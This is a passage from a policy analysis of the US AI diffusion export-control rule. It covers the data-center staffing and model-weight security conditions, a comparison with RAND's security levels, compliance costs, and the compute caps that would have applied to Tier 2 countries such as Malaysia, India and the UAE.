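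Paragraph 18 barred certain people from entering a data center without an escort, including anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, or for a company on a US restricted list. A technician in Malaysia who had once worked for Huawei would have needed an escort. On a literal reading, a Lebanese technician in Dubai who had taught in a state school would have needed one too, because Lebanon is in Country Group D:5. People who had worked for other Tier 3 companies needed extra checks. BIS set no limit on how far back past employment counted for either requirement.

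The staff rules focused on Tier 3 and did not exclude former employees of the host country's intelligence services, so they would have offered little protection if the UAE, for example, had wanted to copy an American model stored in Abu Dhabi.

### Where companies could keep model weights

The three paragraphs with the later deadline also governed model weights, the most valuable thing a spy could copy from an AI data center. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

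A validated company could store covered weights in a Tier 2 country only if a Tier 1 company owned or operated the facility and the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. An Indian company with a National VEU therefore could not have stored those weights in a data center it both owned and operated in India, even if it met every security standard.

The same three paragraphs applied to weights exported under AIA, the exception for Tier 1 companies, even if the facility storing them was not a validated data center. This seems to have included facilities in Tier 1 countries, so an American developer storing a covered model in Frankfurt would have needed FedRAMP High security there. AIA did not require this for the developer's copy in Texas, because keeping it there involves no export.

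### Slowing down a theft

Paragraph 15 required companies to store covered weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. Companies also had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface, meaning any connection through which someone could reach the weights. If a thief could extract the whole model through an interface in six months or less, the company could offer only a narrow service through it, such as answering prompts.

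RAND notes that the weights of frontier models can take up terabytes. To copy a 2-terabyte model within six months, a thief would need to transfer about 127 kilobytes per second. An engineer's ordinary gigabit connection could transfer the model in about four and a half hours, so the company would have had to slow that connection drastically or replace it with a narrow service.

A popular chatbot would also exceed 127 kilobytes per second. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 32,000 tokens per second, enough for about 640 people at 50 tokens per second each. Exceeding that rate would have been acceptable because a chatbot is already a narrow service, though the company still had to protect it against attempts to extract the model.

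BIS weakened the limit by applying the six-month test to each interface separately. A thief using two interfaces at once, each just slow enough to escape the stricter rule, could have taken the whole model in a little over three months. Even so, a slow theft gives the company more time to notice. The rule also made use of the fact that larger models take longer to copy.

### Comparison with RAND's security levels

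RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, notes that it identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack. The levels correspond roughly to these attackers:

| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
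| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

BIS did not say which security level it was aiming for, but a data center that fully met the conditions would probably have been close to SL3. RAND discusses interfaces that resist copying as part of SL3, and paragraph 15 required something similar. The staff checks and insider-threat program also fit that level.

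The conditions fell well short of SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The draft treats FedRAMP High as one of several existing baselines and adds much stricter measures. It calls for a network with no outside connections, whereas BIS allowed customers to use models over the internet. It also calls for chips that protect the model even if the rest of the server is compromised, and for a second authorized person to be present whenever someone enters a secure area.

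BIS justified its controls partly by the risk that countries such as China would obtain advanced models. Stopping a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal a model would require SL4 or SL5. The conditions would have made such a theft harder and more expensive but probably would not have prevented it.

A much stricter standard would have been unrealistic by January 2026. Thiergart and colleagues, working with security staff from leading AI developers, aim to make SL5 possible only by 2028 or 2029, because the buildings and specialized chips take years to prepare. A strict standard abroad would also have achieved less if developers kept weaker security at home, since a thief needs to steal only one copy of the model.

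### Which conditions were new, and what they would have cost

Oracle made the strongest complaint about cost. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at the company, responded to a draft of the rule eight days before its release. He wrote that FedRAMP High existed to protect US government data and that the overwhelming majority of commercial data centers, even in the United States, did not meet it. He predicted that the requirement would "fundamentally change the economics" of building data centers but gave no figures.

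Other evidence supports his description of the existing sites. An Oracle compliance guide lists the company's FedRAMP High authorization under its US Government Cloud. Oracle also tells customers that security attestations generally apply to particular services and sometimes to only one data center or region. Certifying a site in Virginia would therefore not have shown that a site in Malaysia met the standard. In December 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted a business saying that the few data centers built for government might never have enough computing power for AI. At least some certified sites were therefore not where companies were placing large AI clusters.

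Microsoft was in a better position because it already had FedRAMP High authorization for its US commercial cloud. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft asked the government to remove the caps but keep the security standards and the strict requirements on data center operators. This is good evidence that one very large company considered the conditions achievable, but weaker evidence that others could afford them, since Microsoft would have benefited if smaller competitors could not meet them.

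Guards, access logs and staff screening were mostly familiar to large US cloud companies, and the outbound investment rules already applied to them as American companies. The main changes for them would have been certifying foreign sites, limiting data rates around model weights, and reporting the number of chips at each facility to BIS. A cloud company from Tier 2 would have had to adopt more new measures, including the American investment rules and, in some cases, a network without Chinese equipment.

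The burden would also have depended on a site's size. If meeting the conditions added $20 million to the cost of a data center, that would be less than 1 percent of the price of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, at $25,000 each, but 16 percent at a site with 5,000. Glueck's warning is therefore more convincing for the many ordinary cloud data centers with a modest number of AI chips than for the giant clusters that most concerned BIS.

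BIS left it unclear how many sites a company would have had to upgrade. Paragraph 14 applied to "the VEU's datacenters", which could mean either the ones receiving chips under the authorization or every data center the company owned. Glueck had asked whether all existing data centers would have to comply. For a company with hundreds of sites, most of them in Tier 1, the answer would have affected the total cost far more than the price of any single control.

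The conditions would also have created work for the government. The annual outside assessment covered only the federal security controls in paragraph 14, so BIS would have had to check shareholders, military ties, customers and the limits on copying model weights. Microsoft wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve companies faster and enforce the rule. CNAS urged policymakers to match any revised rule to the government's capacity to enforce it.

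## How much compute a Tier 2 country could have obtained in total

The rule set no overall maximum for a Tier 2 country. BIS did not count small orders or chips for validated companies toward the country cap, so a country's total would have depended mostly on how many companies BIS validated.

### Adding the routes together

For one country at the end of 2027, the total is the sum of four amounts:

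- the country cap of 790 million TPP;
- 26.9 million TPP for each small buyer in each of the three years;
- 5.064 billion TPP for each company with a National VEU; and
- 7 percent of the worldwide computing power of each company with a Universal VEU.

A hypothetical country has 20 small buyers that use their full allowance every year, two companies with National VEUs, and two US cloud companies with Universal VEUs. In this example, each cloud company owns 5 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Google owned about that many at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The last column of the table assumes 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a figure explained below.

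| Route | TPP (billions) | H100-equivalents | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | 0.8 | 50,000 | 55 |
| 20 small buyers over three years | 1.6 | 102,000 | 112 |
| Two National VEUs | 10.1 | 640,000 | 704 |
| Two Universal VEUs | 11.1 | 700,000 | 770 |
| Total | 23.6 | 1,492,000 | 1,641 |

The four validated companies account for 90 percent of the total, and the country cap for about 3 percent. If BIS had validated no companies, the country could have obtained 152,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total. Doubling the cap through government assurances would have added 50,000. A third National VEU would have added 320,000, more than twice what all unvalidated buyers combined could have obtained.

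The amount available through Universal VEUs would have grown with the companies' computing capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the two cloud companies had only doubled their capacity each year, each would have owned 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Their 7 percent shares would together have come to 2.8 million, bringing the country's total to 3.6 million.

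Most US cloud companies, however, were smaller than Google. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* described the 7 percent share as "likely amounting to hundreds of thousands of chips". That was true of Google by the end of 2025, when 7 percent of its compute would have been 350,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the five largest US owners (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 percent of the world total. The other four therefore averaged about 2.3 million H100-equivalents each, and 7 percent of that is about 160,000.

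The total without validation is less certain than it appears in the table. The apparent drafting mistake in the small-order exception could have left Gulf buyers with only the country cap. But one paragraph of the regulation seemed to let Tier 1 companies without validation obtain licenses beyond the cap, so US cloud companies might still have built large sites.

*Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the Indian defense think tank IDSA, argues that the limits might have allowed only half as many chips. It gets a country cap of about 25,000 H100s by using Nvidia's speed for sparse matrices, which BIS's technical notes do not allow. Even if BIS had allowed this, only the limits fixed in TPP would have changed. A company's 7 percent share would have contained the same number of H100s, provided that BIS measured all the company's chips the same way.

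### From chips to megawatts

Data-center developers usually describe their plans in megawatts, so comparing those plans with the rule's limits requires a figure for power per chip. At the end of 2024, OpenAI used 0.6 gigawatts of computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and had 386,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A year later, it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts. The power per H100-equivalent fell to 1.1 kilowatts because newer chips do more work per watt.

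These figures are well above the 700 watts that Nvidia lists for an H100 because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If that covers only the chips, doubling it gives about 1.3 kilowatts, between the two figures for OpenAI.

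At 1.1 kilowatts, the country cap is 55 megawatts and the 2027 limit for one National VEU is 352 megawatts. A country buying the newest chips would have reached its cap with less electricity. CSIS gives a power density of up to 130 kilowatts per rack for the GB200, a close relative of the GB300. At that density, the cap's 13,200 GB300s would draw about 24 megawatts before cooling if installed in racks of 72. The comparisons below use 55 megawatts, so they may understate how far some plans exceeded the cap.

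### Malaysia

CSIS expected the rule to hit Malaysia harder than any other country. It projected that Malaysia's data-center capacity would rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, and credited the forecast to SemiAnalysis. But in their SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues give about 3 gigawatts, which they say developers are building "in just a few years". CSIS also cites the firm's separate data-center model, which may be the source of the higher number.

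The two sources also differ on how much of this capacity was for AI. CSIS says nearly half was suitable for Nvidia's most advanced chips, while Patel and colleagues argue that AI is the only plausible use for so much capacity in one place. Half of the 3 gigawatts would be enough for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 27 times the country cap. If all of it were for AI, that would be 55 times the cap. By January 2026, the capacity actually built at DayOne's Nusajaya site alone was more than five times the cap.

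The rule's effect on these plans would have depended on who owned the chips. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, about a fifth of the planned capacity. BIS would have presumptively denied a license for ByteDance to install its own controlled chips there. Malaysian companies could have owned the chips and rented them to ByteDance for permitted uses, but 628 megawatts is enough power for about 570,000 H100-equivalents, and supplying that many would have taken at least two companies with National VEUs.

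The Malaysian conglomerate YTL planned a smaller project, a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and offer cloud services. If half the money had gone to H100s at $25,000 each, YTL would have had 86,000 of them. It would have needed National VEU status, but its plan would have fitted easily within the 2027 limit.

US cloud companies could have taken over much of the rest. The five largest owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had won validation and placed 7 percent of their chips, their full share, in Malaysia, they would have had about 1 million there, or 1.1 gigawatts. That is more than two-thirds of a 1.5-gigawatt AI market. The rule might therefore have affected who owned the chips in Malaysia more than how many there were.

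Some chips sent to Malaysia also later leave the country. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that trade data was consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion in chips through Malaysia to China. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, more than twice the country cap. Smugglers could hardly have moved that many under ordinary licenses without using up the cap, but they could still have used front companies and small orders.

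### Plans in the other countries

The table compares some of the largest plans with the cap's 55 megawatts. Most come from CSIS's February 2025 report. All the figures except Malaysia's may include ordinary computing as well as AI, so the multiples are upper estimates. Many projects were also far from certain.

| Country and plan | Megawatts | Multiple of the country cap | Main owners or users |
|---|---|---|---|
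| Malaysia, AI capacity by 2027 | 1,500 | 27 | Local and Chinese companies, with some US cloud companies |
| India, all planned capacity | 3,000 | 55 | US cloud companies and local firms |
| United Arab Emirates, plans in early 2025 | 406 | 7 | G42 and its data-center company Khazna |
| United Arab Emirates, campus announced in May 2025 | 5,000 | 91 | G42, with US partners |
| Saudi Arabia, possible Google sites | 3,000 | 55 | Google |
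| Brazil, Scala's São Paulo campus | 350 | 6 | Tenants of Scala |
| Brazil, Scala's proposed "AI City" | 4,750 | 86 | Tenants of Scala, none yet named |
| Singapore, expansion pledged in 2024 | 300 | 5 | Various companies |

CSIS considered India better protected than Malaysia because US cloud companies accounted for more of its planned capacity, and their chips would have counted toward those companies' own 7 percent shares. Reliance was in a harder position because it wanted to build a 3-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar for $20 billion to $30 billion, and one National VEU would have covered only about an eighth of it. Reliance could have leased the rest to other validated companies, but it would have needed about eight of them at their full limits.

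India's government planned a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, which would have used only a fifth of the country cap even if all of them had been H100s. IDSA saw the rule as a serious challenge to this plan, but the government would have had a problem only if private companies had used up the cap first.

In the Gulf, G42 and Khazna planned 406 megawatts of capacity across 13 campuses in early 2025, slightly more than one National VEU authorization would have allowed in 2027. The 5-gigawatt campus announced in Abu Dhabi that May was twelve times as large as those 13 combined. It could hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the total for the hypothetical country with four validated companies. To fill it, G42 would have needed either many validated partners or a higher limit.

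According to CSIS, Google was considering a 3-gigawatt pipeline near King Salman Energy Park in Saudi Arabia. With 5 million H100-equivalents worldwide, Google could have installed about 385 megawatts in the country. It would have needed about 39 million worldwide to fill all 3 gigawatts. The Saudi company Humain could have met its near-term needs more easily. The Commerce Department later authorized it to buy 35,000 GB300s, which equal about 133,000 H100s. That is well over the country cap but less than half the 2027 limit for one National VEU.

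**Brazil.** Scala builds data centers for other companies, so the limits would have depended on its tenants. A single tenant with a National VEU could have obtained just enough chips by 2027 to fill Scala's 350-megawatt São Paulo campus. The AI City proposal was much more speculative. Its main attraction was an idle 3-gigawatt substation surrounded by unused wind and hydroelectric power, and it would have cost more than $90 billion. CSIS and Patel and colleagues both thought it could become the world's largest AI site if it were funded.

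Electricity constrained Singapore more than the rule did. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, after projections that data centers could use 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. It has since allowed modest expansions, including 300 megawatts pledged in 2024. The country cap would have limited Singapore if companies without validation had wanted to use more than about a fifth of those 300 megawatts for AI chips.

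**Poland.** Under the cap, Poland could have installed up to 55 megawatts of AI chips before anyone needed validation. That was probably enough for its universities and start-ups, and CSIS did not name Poland among the countries whose data-center plans would suffer most. But one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", if built in Poland, could have used up the country's whole cap. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for CNAS, describes the gigafactory plans as part of a wider effort to depend less on American computing providers.

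### How many countries the cap would have affected

For most Tier 2 countries, the cap allowed far more compute than companies were likely to buy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites University of Oxford research that found data centers suitable for advanced AI in only 32 countries. More than 150 countries had none, and Africa and South America had almost none. IDSA also concluded that most Tier 2 countries needed less than their caps allowed.

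Patel and colleagues estimated that AI chips would account for more than 5 gigawatts of data-center capacity in Tier 2 by 2027, or about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The caps alone allowed more than that, adding up to 7.5 million across about 150 countries. But most of that allowance belonged to countries with no large data centers, and no country could use another's unused allowance.

CSIS counted only four Tier 2 countries with more than 1 gigawatt of planned AI capacity, compared with nine of the eighteen allies. The plans in those four countries were many times larger than the cap. CSIS therefore rejected the argument that the rule hardly mattered because it affected so few countries, noting that Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data-center market by 2026.

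Both readings of the cap are right. The first is better evidence about how many governments would have noticed a shortage of chips, and the second about how much planned investment was at risk. The cap may still have harmed countries that were far below it. Egan argues that the perception of a limit on a country's technical sovereignty may have done as much damage as any practical effect. Israel, for example, convened an emergency panel to discuss its exclusion from Tier 1.

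### Projected effects on the world's computing power

Patel and colleagues expected the rule to change where chips went without greatly reducing the total number shipped. They assumed companies would build more in Tier 1 and US cloud companies would take over some projects in Tier 2.

The rule left room for the second of these shifts. The five largest US owners, with about 14 million H100-equivalents, could have placed a quarter of them, about 3.5 million, outside Tier 1. That comes to 3.9 gigawatts, most of the Tier 2 demand that Patel and colleagues projected for 2027. The allowance would have increased as the companies grew. But the companies would still have had to want the sites, and many of the projects were in countries where one or two of these companies might have reached the 7 percent limit.

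Building more in Tier 1 would have been slower than the projection implies. Egan reports that data centers in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to avoid it. Some projects that the rule pushed out of Malaysia might therefore have started years later.

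CSIS expected Australia to gain the most if companies moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1 countries. Australia had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, plentiful energy and companies experienced in building data centers for the large cloud providers. Half of the eighteen allies had more than 1 gigawatt planned, so companies leaving Tier 2 would have had several places to go. But none of these plans guaranteed spare capacity, because they were made before the rule gave companies a reason to move.

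Using SemiAnalysis data, CSIS reported that the United States already had over 50 percent of global AI data-center capacity and that Tier 1 had more than 75 percent. The rule required the same proportions of each US company with a Universal VEU. On this evidence, the rule would mostly have preserved the existing distribution and prevented Tier 2 from gaining a much larger share.

Several assumptions behind these projections are now out of date. CSIS expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to have relatively little confirmed capacity through 2027, with their largest projects coming later, but Epoch AI now projects that Stargate UAE alone will have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Announced plans have also grown, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists gigawatt-scale projects totaling 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil. The total of 16 gigawatts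 is about three times what Patel and colleagues expected AI chips to use in all of Tier 2 by 2027, although many of these sites will open after 2027 or not at all.

Patel and colleagues also doubted that Western demand would make up for Nvidia's lost sales in China, because H100 prices were falling. But demand outside China grew so fast that Chinese customers' share of the world's AI computing power fell to about 5 percent at the end of 2025, while total capacity was more than tripling each year. This strengthens their main conclusion. If BIS had refused a license for chips going to Malaysia, Nvidia could probably have easily sold them to someone else.

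The same growth would have made the fixed limits much tighter. The country cap equals 0.3 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. If growth continued at that rate for two more years, the cap would equal less than 0.03 percent of the world total. The limits for US cloud companies were set as shares of their total computing power and would have grown with it, so these companies would probably have owned an increasing proportion of the chips in Tier 2.

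Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated even without the rule. The five largest US owners held 63 percent of the world's total in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. These figures count chips by owner rather than by location, so they don't show whether Tier 2 countries' share of the total has risen since the Commerce Department abandoned the rule.

Chinese suppliers would have been a poor alternative for countries that reached their caps. CSIS worried that resentment would gradually push Tier 2 countries away from American technology, but it did not expect Huawei to replace Nvidia in the near term. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A company in Malaysia or the UAE that ran out of American chips would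 probably have had to rent from a US cloud company, seek validation or wait.
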